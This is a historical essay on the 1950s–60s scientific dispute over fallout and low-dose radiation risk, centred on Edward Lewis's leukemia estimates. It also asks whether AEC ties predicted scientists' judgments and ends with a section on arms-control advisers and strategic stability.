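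Because the fallout descends so slowly, *Statement on Radioactive Fallout* (Bugher, Burnett and colleagues, 1957) considered only long-lived substances when estimating the worldwide danger. The most important was strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium and passes from soil to grass to cows, then through milk into human bone, where it irradiates the marrow that makes blood cells. Growing children take up the most. According to a study that the Atomic Energy Commission listed, people around the world had an average of 0.12 micromicrocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the fall of 1955. That was a ten-thousandth of the permissible concentration, although a few people had ten times the average.

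### Genes, cancer and the shape of a curve

Geneticists were the first to warn about fallout. Hermann Muller had discovered in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, in proportion to the dose. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron 2003), a history sympathetic to the geneticists, describes a speech that Alfred Sturtevant of Caltech gave in June 1954. Sturtevant said there was almost certainly no dose too small to cause mutations, that successive doses added up, and that nearly all the mutations were harmful to later generations. He was angry that Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had called the radiation from the tests "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way to human beings." But Sturtevant thought the tests might be worth the risk.

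Genetic damage was very hard to count, because it would appear over many generations and nobody could safely extrapolate from flies to people. Cancer would appear in people already alive, so scientists could in principle look for it. But it was much less clear that a small dose could cause cancer at all.

There were two main positions:

- **Threshold:** the body can repair or tolerate a small dose, so radiation causes no cancer until the dose passes some limit.
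- **Linear no-threshold:** the extra risk is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero.

Doctors who believed radiation was harmless below some threshold dose were comparing it to ordinary poisons. One sleeping pill a night does little harm, but a month's supply taken at once can kill. Geneticists reasoned from mutations instead. If radiation can start a cancer by damaging a gene in a single cell, half as much radiation should damage half as many cells and start half as many cancers.

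The risk could also follow a curve that is nearly flat at low doses but never quite zero. Suppose 100 units of radiation cause 10,000 cancers in a large population. At one unit, the linear model predicts 100 cancers, a curve that rises with the square of the dose predicts one, and a threshold model predicts none. Evidence against the linear model therefore does not necessarily support a threshold.

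### Lewis's four groups

Edward Lewis, a fruit fly geneticist at Caltech, did not start out believing that cancer followed the linear model. In a memo of November 1955, he called a simple proportional relationship unlikely, and assumed one only to get a rough number. He changed his mind after studying the available data on people. His paper "Leukemia and Ionizing Radiation" came out in *Science* on May 17, 1957. It used four groups:

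- survivors of the bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose doses he estimated from their distance from the explosion
- adults who had received X-ray treatment for ankylosing spondylitis, an arthritis of the spine
- infants whose doctors had used X-rays to treat an enlarged thymus gland
- American radiologists, who had absorbed radiation at work over many years

According to Caron, Lewis estimated that if a million people each received one rad of radiation, about two of them would develop leukemia as a result in each following year. Two other researchers had independently arrived at three. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, about the same as a roentgen for this purpose.

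The data for the survivors and the spondylitis patients both fit a straight line reasonably well. The radiologists, by contrast, had received their radiation in small amounts. They developed leukemia at about five times the rate of other doctors, and their risk per rad was similar to that of the bomb survivors. If the body could easily repair the damage from a small daily dose, the radiologists' risk per rad should have been much lower. Lewis concluded that the data gave no evidence of a threshold, a weaker claim than saying there was none.

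A congressional committee held hearings on fallout from May 27 to June 7, 1957. Lewis admitted to the committee that he had only one small set of data for doses below 100 rem (another, nearly equivalent unit), and that fallout doses were far lower than that. He thought the only prudent course was to assume that harm rose in proportion to dose. Ernest Pollard, a Yale biophysicist, supported him, arguing that the government would be a bit too careful if it wrongly assumed there was no threshold, but that people would die if it wrongly assumed there was one.

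The pathologist Shields Warren replied that policy should follow the most probable model, which he believed was a threshold model. Jacob Furth, who had studied leukemia for almost thirty years, called the geneticists' view "mere speculation" and said that all the experiments that used radiation to cause leukemia pointed to a threshold.

Two longer criticisms followed in 1958. The statistician A. W. Kimball pointed out that Lewis had used the same curve to convert distance into dose for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though the bombs and terrain were different. Kimball thought the agreement among the four groups might be luck, but he added that the same data could not establish a threshold either. Austin Brues, a radiobiologist, reexamined the distant survivors who had developed leukemia. Lewis had estimated that people at that distance received about 50 rem on average. Brues noted that these patients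 had suffered acute radiation sickness, so they had probably received at least 100 rem. His objection was a good one because it removed some of the little evidence Lewis had at lower doses.

### One number, two verdicts

Lewis told the committee that fallout was giving Americans about 0.001 roentgen a year, on a conservative estimate. Suppose the tests continued at the same rate until the average American had received thirty years of this, or 0.03 rad. There were about 170 million Americans. On the linear model:

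1. One person's added risk of leukemia each year is 2 in a million × 0.03, which is 0.06 in a million, or about 1 in 17 million.
2. The country's added cases each year are 0.06 in a million × 170 million, which is about 10.

This matches Lewis's own estimate of ten deaths a year. He estimated that the toll at the time was lower, at one to three a year, because the fallout was still accumulating.

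About 11,400 Americans a year were already dying of leukemia. That total varies by roughly a hundred from year to year by chance alone, so nobody could have found the ten extra deaths in the statistics. The same difficulty weakened an argument by the chemist Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner. Libby noted that people living a mile above sea level get twice as much radiation from cosmic rays, and that Denver had no epidemic of cancer. But Lewis's estimate did not predict one. Cosmic rays deliver roughly 0.03 rad a year at sea level, so doubling them would add about 0.9 rad over thirty years. By Lewis's estimate, that would cause about one extra case of leukemia a year in a city of half a million, on top of more than thirty from other causes.

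Libby and Lewis described the risk from testing in similar terms, and both descriptions are true of the same ten deaths. Libby called the risk extremely small compared with risks that people accept every day. Lewis called the number of victims "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, "but after all, it does correspond to somebody."

The October 1957 statement by Bugher and colleagues shows even more clearly that estimates of harm did not settle the dispute. *Atom Tests "Should Be Kept To Minimum"*, in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* (1957), reported their estimate that fallout might eventually cause up to 196 leukemia deaths a year in the United States. Their total was much higher than Lewis's because they assumed a larger dose from outside the body and added the dose from strontium-90 in bone. They also expected 160 to 800 more children a year to be born with genetic defects,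 compared with 80,000 from natural causes. They still called the harm "well within tolerable limits," given the benefit to national security. Warren signed the statement, although in June he had doubted that strontium-90 would cause any leukemia.

Linus Pauling multiplied Lewis's risk per rad by the population of the world and announced that each year of testing would kill 8,000 people through leukemia. Lewis thought this was exaggerated, since most of the fallout stayed in the northern hemisphere. But Pauling and Libby would have disagreed even if they had a perfect estimate. Harrison Brown, a geochemist at Caltech, objected that the tests killed people all over the world indiscriminately. A villager in Africa got no obvious benefit from American or Soviet bombs, so it is odd to compare the villager's risk with one that a skier or driver chooses to take.

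Strauss said that the radiation could not harm anyone in any way, a claim about biology that nobody had the evidence to make. Saying that a stronger defense justifies ten deaths a year, or 196, is instead a judgment about values, and someone can make it honestly.

### Iodine and the treaty

In June 1957 the Federation of American Scientists' executive committee again called for a UN-monitored international ban on testing large weapons. The committee believed that monitors outside a country's borders could detect explosions above 100 kilotons, and perhaps much smaller ones (FAS 1957). A voluntary moratorium on testing began in 1958 and lasted three years.

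During the moratorium Lewis identified a danger that had been overlooked because scientists were concentrating on long-lived substances. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, so hardly any survives a slow descent from the stratosphere. But some fallout comes down quickly, cows eat it with their grass, and their milk reaches children within days. The iodine then collects in the thyroid gland. Lewis used measurements of milk from five American regions between March 1957 and September 1958, and found that infants' thyroids had received about 18 times the adult dose. The average dose to the thyroids of infants and children was one to two times the dose from natural sources. The AEC had been telling the public that fallout doses were far below the natural level, which may have been right for the average over the whole body but was wrong for children's thyroids.

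The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States did so two weeks later. Both countries tested more in 1962 than in any other year. Lewis told Congress that year that past tests might cause between 80 and 1,600 thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of 40 million American children. He also explained why fallout could be dangerous even if there were a threshold. Some children lived where fallout was unusually heavy, and others had already had enough medical X-rays to be near the threshold, so a little more radiation could push them over it. On the linear model, only the average dose matters, so local hot spots are less alarming.

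The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. It did not ban underground tests because the negotiators had given up on finding a system that could detect all of them. The treaty ended most new fallout, but scientists still had not settled whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation did no harm.

### What later studies found

Later research supported Lewis's estimate fairly well at high doses. *Radiation Leukemogenesis*, a review in the *American Journal of Medicine*, put the risk at 1 to 2 cases per million people per rad per year for single doses of about 100 roentgens or more. Below that, it described the data as inadequate for prediction.

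Leukemia also turned out to be only part of the harm. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* reports that by the mid-1960s there was good evidence of extra solid cancers among heavily exposed survivors, though the relative increase was smaller than for leukemia. Lewis had warned the committee in 1957 that other cancers might matter more than leukemia.

Later evidence gives some support to Kimball's suspicion about the four groups, though Lewis saw no substance in the criticism. In *A parallel analysis of cancer mortality among atomic bomb survivors and patients*, Darby, Nakashima and Kato compared the spondylitis patients with survivors who had received at least 100 rad. The patients' bone marrow had absorbed more than twice the dose, but they had only half the risk of radiation-induced leukemia, so their risk per rad was about a quarter of the survivors'. The risk also changed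 over time, whereas Lewis's formula assumes it is constant from year to year. *Leukemia mortality after X-ray treatment for ankylosing spondylitis* followed the patients until 1992. For the kinds of leukemia that radiation is thought to cause, their death rate was eleven times the expected rate in the first few years after treatment, but less than twice the expected rate after 25 years.

A straight-line relation between dose and risk has fit some leukemias but not others. *Work-related leukemia*, a systematic review, cites a 2009 study of the bomb survivors in which acute myeloid leukemia followed a curve, with small doses doing less harm than a straight line predicts, while two other types followed a straight line. For workers who cleaned up after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, the same review cites one study that found leukemia risk rose with dose and another that found no significant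 increase, though its margin of error included a tripling of the risk. For fallout itself, Russ (2007), in *Ionizing Radiation and Childhood Leukemia*, cites a study that linked leukemia in children downwind of the Nevada test site to their estimated doses.

Experts still disagree about low doses. In the mid-2000s, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences kept the linear model, while the French Academy of Sciences decided that nobody could reliably extrapolate from high doses to low ones. The linear model still governs radiation protection at work and emergency planning around nuclear plants. *Addressing Risk Perceptions of Low-Dose Radiation Exposure* asserts that there is no evidence that doses below a threshold cause cancer. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Chernobyl and Nevada findings, though a defender could question the dose estimates in both.

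The dispute is now partly about history. Between 2009 and 2025, the toxicologist Edward Calabrese published a long series of articles accusing Muller and other geneticists, later including Lewis, of misrepresenting their data. *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, an article about a student of Muller's whose fly experiments found no safe dose, objects that the accused scientists were all dead by the time Calabrese wrote. Even if the accusations were true, they would not settle the medical question, because the case for the linear model in humans now rests mostly on studies of people.

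Counting cases is unlikely to settle the dispute either. When most cases of a disease have other causes, detecting the effect of a tenth of the dose requires studying about a hundred times as many people. The best human evidence starts at doses hundreds or thousands of times larger than the 0.03 rad in Lewis's calculation, so any estimate of deaths from fallout still depends on the curve assumed between those doses and zero.

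## Did employers and funders predict judgments of fallout risk?

Scientists who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were mostly calmer about fallout than scientists who did not, as the dependence claim predicts. But the AEC's medical experts were mostly physicians, who tended to be calmer than geneticists, so their profession may explain some of the difference. Testing whether the employer mattered requires looking at people who break the pattern, such as geneticists at AEC laboratories and critics with AEC grants. The fallout dispute of 1954 to 1963 is the best test available because it included a few of both.

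Whether tiny doses of radiation cause cancer is a separate question from whether better weapons justified any resulting deaths. Where scientists worked predicted their views on that justification much better than their views on the biology.

### Fourteen scientists

| Scientist | Employer | Research money | Field | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willard Libby | AEC (commissioner) | AEC | Chemistry | Risk extremely small beside everyday risks |
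| Shields Warren | Boston hospital; AEC adviser and former AEC division head | Unclear | Pathology | Threshold probable, harm tolerable |
| Austin Brues | Argonne National Laboratory | AEC | Medicine, radiobiology | Straight-line relation improbable |
| Hardin Jones | University of California Radiation Laboratory | AEC | Physiology | Lewis's estimate sound, perhaps too low |
| Edward Teller | University of California, Livermore | AEC | Physics | Risk trivial, tests necessary |
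| Albert Latter | Rand Corporation | Air Force | Physics | Same as Teller |
| William Russell | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | AEC | Mouse genetics | No dose genetically safe |
| James Neel | University of Michigan | AEC | Human genetics | No dose genetically safe, but no harm detected in survivors' children |
| Hermann Muller | Indiana University | Rockefeller Foundation, among others | Genetics | No dose genetically safe |
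| Alfred Sturtevant | Caltech | Rockefeller Foundation, among others | Genetics | No dose genetically safe, but tests possibly worth it |
| Edward Lewis | Caltech | Caltech; AEC for another project | Genetics | No evidence of a threshold for leukemia |
| Linus Pauling | Caltech | Rockefeller Foundation, among others | Chemistry | 8,000 leukemia deaths for each year of testing |
| Ralph Lapp | Self-employed | Unclear | Physics | Hazard serious and understated |
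| Barry Commoner | Washington University in St. Louis | Unclear | Biology | Strontium-90 a threat to public health |

In their 1958 book *Our Nuclear Future*, Teller and Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. Commoner helped start the Committee for Nuclear Information. *Better Dead than Red, or Not?* (Fazzi, 2024) describes how the committee told the public about strontium-90 in teeth and bones.

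Of the eight scientists in the table with AEC or Air Force ties, five were reassuring about fallout, while the other six scientists were all worried. But these people are famous because they took part in a public quarrel, so they are not a fair sample of scientists. A chemist at a small college who thought fallout was harmless, for example, had little reason to write about it.

It is also unclear who counts as an AEC employee. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the agency employed about 6,700 people directly in 1952, while its contractors employed about 135,000. Brues, Jones, Teller and Russell all worked for contractors. Although the AEC paid for Jones's laboratory, he called Lewis's work a very good reconstruction of the data and told Congress that the true risk could be much higher.

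Funding is harder to trace than employment, and Lewis's case shows why it is also harder to interpret. His leukemia study challenged an AEC position, and Caron found that Caltech paid for it out of general funds. But in the same year the AEC was supporting his research on reverse mutation and gene duplication in flies, and it also funded the study of Japanese bomb survivors that provided some of his best evidence.

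Russell's work at Oak Ridge, which the AEC paid for, is another case that funding doesn't easily explain. He found that mice mutated more easily than fruit flies, which raised estimates of the danger to people. In 1958 he found that slow exposure caused fewer mutations than sudden exposure, which lowered those estimates.

### How the geneticists got involved

Carolyn Kopp's 1979 article *The Origins of the American Scientific Debate over Fallout Hazards* traces the dispute to AEC officials' public claims that the tests could not hurt anyone, which prompted geneticists to speak up. Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025), in *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*, agree, and add that the exaggerated claims provoked even scientists who had worked closely with the AEC. The agency attributed the criticism to "emotionalism."

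Some insiders had been worried for years. Hermann Lisco, a pathologist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, showed that radium and plutonium could cause tumors, and complained that nobody was discussing the physical hazards frankly enough. David Bradley, a radiological safety officer at the 1946 Bikini tests, wrote a best seller about the hazards. In June 1947 the AEC's Medical Board of Review called the need for research on radioactive substances "urgent and extensive." Fazzi describes how the AEC responded by setting up a Division of Biology and Medicine under Shields Warren.

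The AEC did not put geneticists in policy-making positions, according to *Atomic testing and population genetics* (1993). Geneticists at the time disagreed about whether most genetic variation is harmful, as Muller believed, or often useful, as Theodosius Dobzhansky believed. AEC officials misrepresented both camps by arguing that low doses of radiation were genetically insignificant at worst and beneficial at best. A geneticist in a senior post might have stopped them from saying this. The AEC made its staff calmer about genetic damage by filling its senior posts with people from other fields, not by changing anyone's mind.

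The AEC also tried to limit what critics could say. In 1955 Muller submitted a paper to an international conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The AEC kept him off the American delegation, so he could attend but not take part in the discussion. It said his paper was unsuitable for a conference on peaceful uses because it mentioned the bombing of Hiroshima. Muller sat in the audience during the session on genetic effects, and the other scientists gave him a standing ovation.

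The explanation is hard to take seriously, given that Muller had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations. The AEC gained very little by excluding him. George Beadle, who chaired Caltech's biology division, wrote an editorial in *Science* calling for free and open discussion of radiation hazards, even though his division took AEC money. Muller had tenure and a worldwide reputation, so the AEC could stop him from giving a speech but could do little else to him. A young geneticist applying for a first AEC grant might have taken the episode as a warning.

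### The National Academy's panels of 1956

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private body, sponsored the National Academy of Sciences' study of the biological effects of atomic radiation, published in June 1956. *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56* (Adams, 2014) recounts that members of the foundation's board had noticed how confused the public was and asked their colleague Detlev Bronk, who was also the Academy's president, for definite answers. The Academy set up six panels, on genetics, pathology, meteorology, oceans and fisheries, agriculture, and radioactive waste.

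The study was privately funded but not fully independent. Bronk had served on the AEC's Medical Board of Review, and the Academy's scientists negotiated the report with the AEC and Britain's Medical Research Council. Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's natural sciences program, chaired the genetics panel. At least four panel members, including Muller and Sturtevant, had received Rockefeller grants.

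The genetics panel concluded that even the smallest dose of radiation does genetic harm, and recommended that people receive no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources in their first thirty years. Its members agreed much less about the amount of damage. Calabrese (2023), in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, reports that Beadle's estimate of the mutations from 10 roentgens ranged from 100,000 to 200 million, and accuses the panel of deliberately hiding how uncertain and divided it was.

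Shields Warren chaired the pathology panel, which covered harm to people already alive. The Academy's report contained very little about cancer. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist then studying radiation and leukemia, recalled that the American and British committees both made clear that nobody could yet quantify the risks. The Academy nevertheless accepted a strontium-90 level for the general public of one-tenth the limit for atomic workers. Lewis calculated a year later that this level would raise the American leukemia rate by 5 to 10 percent.

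The Rockefeller Foundation paid for both panels, so the funder cannot explain why the genetics panel was more worried than the pathology panel. The genetics panel included Russell, from Oak Ridge, and Neel, who had tracked more than 76,000 pregnancies among Japanese survivors with AEC support and found no detectable effect of the bombs on the children. Neel did not take this result as proof of safety, because geneticists had expected the effect to be too small for such a study to find. Every member supported the panel's report, so AEC money did not divide the geneticists, at least on genetic damage.

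In Britain, the Medical Research Council published its own report in the same month. Higuchi writes in *Political Fallout* that the two committees reached similarly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage from the tests but strongly disagreed about cancer from strontium-90. A panel can believe that every dose of radiation does genetic harm and still be reassuring about fallout, if it also believes that fallout adds very little to the dose people get from medical X-rays.

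### Training as a rival explanation

Jolly (2004), in *Thresholds of uncertainty*, attributes much of the dispute to differences between disciplines. Geneticists and physicians disagreed about thresholds and about what to tell the public. Geneticists thought they had a duty to warn people, while physicians thought it irresponsible to frighten them by publicizing improbable hazards.

Jolly's account suggests a reason other than money for physicians to keep quiet. A doctor who used X-rays every day, and saw patients refuse them out of fear, could sincerely believe that loud talk about radiation did more harm than fallout.

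The congressional hearings of June 1957 provide a very small test of whether employers predicted scientists' judgments of fallout risk. On June 3, six scientists discussed Lewis's evidence together. The three physicians, Brues, Warren and the radiologist Hymer Friedell of Western Reserve University's medical school, were skeptical of the straight-line relation between dose and leukemia. Jones, Lewis and the Yale biophysicist Ernest Pollard, who were not physicians, defended it. Employer was a weaker predictor than profession, since Brues and Jones both worked at AEC laboratories but took opposite sides.

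Six people are too few to prove much, and the physicians among them had closer ties to the AEC, since Warren had run its medical division and Friedell had been a medical officer on the Manhattan Project. Training predicted opinions in this group better than employer did, but the AEC had chosen to rely on people with medical training.

Warren's views are hard to explain as loyalty to the agency. He chaired the pathology panel but also sat on the genetics panel, and so backed its finding that every dose damages genes. A year later he argued for a threshold in leukemia. Someone who only wanted to protect the AEC would have resisted both ideas. Fazzi also reports that in 1946, before the AEC existed, Warren had said that the bombs left "no residual effect of any significance" on the survivors. His calm therefore didn't come from the AEC, though it may owe something to official work, because he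 was already investigating the bombings for the government.

Pauling's petition against nuclear testing comes closest to a mass survey of scientists' opinions. He launched it on May 15, 1957, and had 2,000 American signatures within two weeks. By the time he presented it to the United Nations, 11,021 scientists from 49 countries had signed. According to Caron, a third were biologists, 17 percent physicists, 15 percent biochemists and 14 percent chemists. Pauling said that few of the biologists he approached had refused to sign, but many physicists had, some because they had no personal knowledge of the dangers.

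The dependence claim would explain this, since physics relied so heavily on defense money, but so would a tendency for people to sign petitions about subjects they understand. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing who employed the signers, which Caron does not report, and having a list of everyone who refused. The petition also called for an international treaty, so signing it meant more than agreeing about biology. Beadle, who had protested against Muller's exclusion from the Geneva discussion, thought the signers had gone too far by making political claims in the name of science.

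### Politics and secret information

Beadle thought much of the disagreement came from views about war. People who believed a large nuclear arsenal would prevent war tended to treat the hazards of testing as negligible, while those who believed it made war more likely felt an "almost irresistible tendency" to support their position with arguments that only sounded scientific. This is politically motivated reasoning, which could affect even a scientist who had never applied for a grant.

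People with the same employer could disagree sharply, as they did at Caltech in October 1956. Ten Caltech physicists published a statement supporting a proposal by Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, that the United States stop nuclear testing as long as other countries did. Several had worked on the bomb, including Robert Christy, who had helped design the Nagasaki weapon at Los Alamos and now wanted worldwide disarmament. The next day Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, and the chairman of its trustees publicly condemned the statement. John McCone, then a trustee and later chairman of the AEC, wrote DuBridge a strong letter about it.

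DuBridge argued that the people in charge of the weapons program had assured him that the tests were important, and that his own government contacts had convinced him. He had strong connections with the AEC, answered to a conservative board, and led a mostly liberal faculty. Caltech paid both DuBridge and the physicists, but keeping the government and the trustees happy was his job. Dependence may therefore have affected university administrators more than the researchers under them.

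DuBridge's contacts also gave him information the faculty lacked, or at least he thought they did. Lewis had failed to get a security clearance. He believed this was because he had once gone to play chess at the home of a man who turned out to be running a Communist group. Beadle had to carry Lewis's flies to a nuclear test. In November 1955 Lewis complained that the AEC's most authoritative published fallout curves left out the periods when tests were under way and covered only the northeastern United States in detail. Without better measurements, he could not work out the average dose Americans had received.

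After Pauling predicted 1,000 leukemia deaths from a British test, Libby wrote to him that the AEC probably knew more about fallout than Pauling did, but conceded that nobody there knew as much about leukemia. Honest people with different pieces of the evidence could easily have reached different estimates.

In October 1957, Bugher and colleagues, who advised the AEC on biology and medicine, published an estimate of leukemia deaths that was far higher than Lewis's, yet they still found the harm tolerable. This is the best evidence that closeness to the AEC went with a willingness to accept the deaths rather than with a low estimate of them. Sturtevant is a partial exception, because he was independent of the agency and still thought the tests might be worth the risk.

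The AEC may have organized some of the criticism of Lewis's paper. After *Science* published the paper with a favorable editorial, Lewis met several senior AEC people in the elevator on their way to see the editor. He later said that they demanded steps to counter his article, and that the AEC immediately "alerted" Brues and the Oak Ridge statistician A. W. Kimball to attack it. The evidence is mostly Lewis's memory, decades afterward. It would also have been odd for the AEC to order Kimball's criticism, since it counted against a threshold as well.

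### The charge that geneticists exaggerated

Funding could have biased the critics as well. Calabrese argues that members of the genetics panel exaggerated the danger partly to win money for their field. He relies on letters that the historian Michael Seltzer found, and Adams quotes the most damaging of them.

In 1957 Milislav Demerec, who had sat on the panel, wrote to Dobzhansky that he had trouble "keeping a straight face" when people talked about the tremendous dangers of radiation, and that a number of prominent geneticists agreed with him. Dobzhansky replied that they both cared about their field and would "stretch a point when necessary" to help it. He thought the public scare was useful because it might lead the government to pay for research it would not otherwise support.

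These letters are embarrassing. Demerec's shows a gap between what a panel member believed in private and what the panel told the public. The same kind of gap would help show that AEC scientists were hiding their doubts, so the evidence should be judged by the same standard in both cases.

But the letters do not support the whole charge. The men wrote them the year after the report came out, and Dobzhansky was not on the panel. In the same letter he warned Demerec not to stretch the point "to the breaking point," because absurd overstatements tend to backfire. Muller had been saying since 1927 that mutations rise in proportion to dose, long before the federal government funded fallout research. Lewis based his leukemia estimate on data from human patients and survivors, so a plot among fly geneticists would not explain it.

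It is also unclear who would have rewarded the exaggeration. The AEC was a main funder of radiation genetics, and alarming the public about its bomb tests seems a risky way to seek its grants, though a frightened Congress might have told the agency to spend more on genetics. Adams suggests the Rockefeller Foundation instead, because it wanted to protect oil and gas from nuclear power, but he offers no document in which anyone at the foundation states that motive.

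According to a comment on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Marcia McNutt, then the editor of *Science*, thought it would be "silly" to retract the genetics panel's paper. The commenter accepted this but wanted the journal to commission a new article on the history. A retraction would provide little evidence about the geneticists' motives.

### Other governments' scientists

The Soviet government wanted a test ban, or at least the credit for proposing one, so its scientists had the opposite incentive to the AEC's. Between 1956 and 1958, a United Nations committee assessed the hazards of fallout. Higuchi describes how its American and British sponsors tried to steer it toward a reassuring conclusion, while Soviet physicists and geneticists helped their government's campaign by stressing the danger. In both blocs, scientists acting in an official role tended to judge the risk as their governments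 wanted.

This is some of the better evidence for the dependence claim, because the direction of the bias changes with the patron. However, governments choose their delegates, and Moscow had no reason to send scientists who thought fallout was harmless. The Soviet geneticists also had their own motive for campaigning about radiation and heredity. It let them show that their science mattered at a time when followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics, still had great power over Soviet biology.

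The Atomic Scientists' Association, Britain's main organization of nuclear scientists, tried to stay objective and out of politics, and several of its members worked for the government. Laucht (2015), in *Scientists, the Public, the State*, finds that both facts made its relationship with the government ambivalent. The association wanted to warn people about fallout without seeming to oppose official policy.

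In April 1957, a month before Britain's first hydrogen bomb test, the association did publish a warning in *New Scientist* about the hazards of strontium-90. It wrote to the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Health and the prime minister's private secretary just before the newspapers reported the statement. An organization that included government employees therefore criticized the safety of a government program at a very inconvenient time, though it seems to have done so carefully. Public employment may have affected the members' tone and choice of topic more than their opinion of strontium-90.

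### Gofman and Tamplin

The clearest exception to the pattern came from inside an AEC laboratory after the test ban. In 1963 John Gofman, a physician with a doctorate in nuclear chemistry, agreed to direct the AEC's research on radiation risk at Livermore, where his former student Arthur Tamplin worked under him. Calabrese, who tells this story, is a severe critic of both men, so he is unlikely to make them look better than they were.

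Gofman and Tamplin did not start out as critics. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin found the claim grossly exaggerated, which made him popular at Livermore. But he also concluded that the tests might have caused up to about 4,000 infant deaths. AEC officials wanted him to publish that estimate in a genetics journal that few people read, and he and Gofman angrily refused.

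By then they were also looking at nuclear power plants. The AEC's emission standard allowed an average public exposure of 0.17 rem a year, a figure that came from the 1956 genetics panel. The panel had set a limit of 10 over thirty years and assumed that medicine already used up half of it, and the remaining 5 divided by 30 is about 0.17. Nobody had designed the number with cancer in mind. Gofman and Tamplin applied it to cancer as follows:

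1. A person exposed to the full limit from birth to age thirty would receive about 5 rem.
2. They assumed that each rem raised a person's yearly risk of cancer by 1 percent, so 5 rem would raise it by 5 percent.
3. About 280 Americans in every 100,000 developed cancer each year, and 5 percent of 280 is 14.
4. Among roughly 100 million Americans over thirty, that would mean 14,000 extra cancers a year.

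They added 2,000 for young children's greater sensitivity, and later doubled the total to 32,000 by assuming that radiation was twice as potent. The estimate assumes that everyone received the maximum, and is not based on what power plants were actually emitting. Calabrese argues that they adjusted their assumptions to reach a number they already had in mind. About ten years later, expert committees that also used a straight-line model put the risk some ten times lower.

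Two scientists on the AEC's payroll overestimated the danger of a technology that the AEC had a legal duty to promote. If an AEC salary reliably made people underestimate the danger of radiation, neither man should have reached these conclusions, especially after being praised for a paper that helped the agency. Gofman was also a physician, which makes him an exception to Jolly's pattern too.

The reaction of Gofman and Tamplin's employer, Livermore, does fit the dependence claim. Gofman took the argument to the Senate in early 1970, and the National Academy set up a new committee to check the numbers. The committee recommended the linear model for cancer and did not reject the question or the method. But Livermore had become so hostile that both men eventually left.

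## Did scientific advisers restrain weapons programs or serve them?

Physicists who advised the government had much more say over weapons than the fallout critics, and closer ties to the organizations that built them. Their admirers think they slowed the arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits American and Soviet physicists with repeatedly improving national and international policy. Benjamin Wilson, the historian who studied the laser consultants, disagrees, arguing in *Strange Stability* (2025) that scientists famous as independent critics of the arms race in fact represented the institutions that profited from it.

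Wilson, who calls these advisers "R&D elites," told the Harvard Gazette that they always argued for more research and development to make better weapons. They also had money at stake, according to a 2025 Publishers Weekly review of *Strange Stability*, because the scientists who warned the public were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects.

Wilson makes two charges that are hard to reconcile. He thinks these scientists sometimes deceived themselves and unknowingly served forces they claimed to oppose. But he also accuses them of concealment in chapters titled "Concealing Conflicts" and "Performing Opposition," and people usually know when they are performing.

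### Strategic stability

Strategic stability means that neither nuclear power would strike first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. It depends on whether each side's weapons could survive an attack.

Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each missile has a 90 percent chance of destroying an enemy missile that stands in the open. A country that fires all its missiles first leaves its enemy with about 10. If both countries put their missiles in hardened silos and the chance drops to 20 percent, the enemy keeps about 80 and can destroy the attacker's cities. Neither country then has a reason to fire first. Putting missiles on submarines has the same effect because the enemy can't find them.

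A defense that can stop 10 missiles from reaching the attacker's cities hardly matters if the enemy has 80 surviving missiles, but if the enemy has only 10, it might let the attacker escape retaliation altogether. On this theory, defending cities can therefore be dangerous, while defending missile silos is safer because it helps the weapons meant for retaliation survive.

The economist Thomas Schelling usually gets credit for the idea of strategic stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes Wilson's remark that one could tell the history of arms control debates after 1960 largely as arguments over which policies were stabilizing. But Wilson denies that the policies followed from the theory. He argues that American strategists talked about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, and that they later applied the concept inconsistently, often to justify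 policies they wanted for other reasons. He also thinks they borrowed much of their vocabulary, and in an extract from his book he traces the noun "deterrence" to an English criminologist of the 1850s.

The borrowing proves very little, since borrowed ideas can be good and people often work out the theory behind a practice after they have started it. Inconsistency is a more serious problem. The theory gives definite answers in the example above, but the same interceptor missiles could defend a city or a silo. An adviser could therefore call nearly the same equipment destabilizing one year and stabilizing the next, depending on what officials planned to defend with it.

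Wilson thinks the talk of stability displaced disarmament, which would have meant getting rid of both the weapons and the means of making them. Arms controllers answered that nobody could verify disarmament, and that the first country to rearm would have a huge advantage. This argument was very convenient for military research organizations, as Wilson points out, but it may also have been correct. If negotiators in 1963 could not verify a ban on underground tests, finding a few hidden bombs would presumably have been harder.

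### Development without deployment

In *Learning from Scientific Myths of the Nuclear Age*, Matias (2026) draws lessons for AI policy from Wilson's book and singles out what Wilson calls the "doctrine of development without deployment." The historian Kate Brown, in an endorsement of Wilson's book, describes the doctrine as liberal experts calling for perpetual investment in better bombs while arguing that nobody should ever deploy them.

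An adviser could have decent reasons, unrelated to money, to recommend research on missile defenses but oppose building them. Through research, the adviser might think, the United States would learn what a Soviet defense could do and how to get warheads past it, and would have something ready if the Soviets built a good one. Deployment, however, would push the Soviets to build more missiles.

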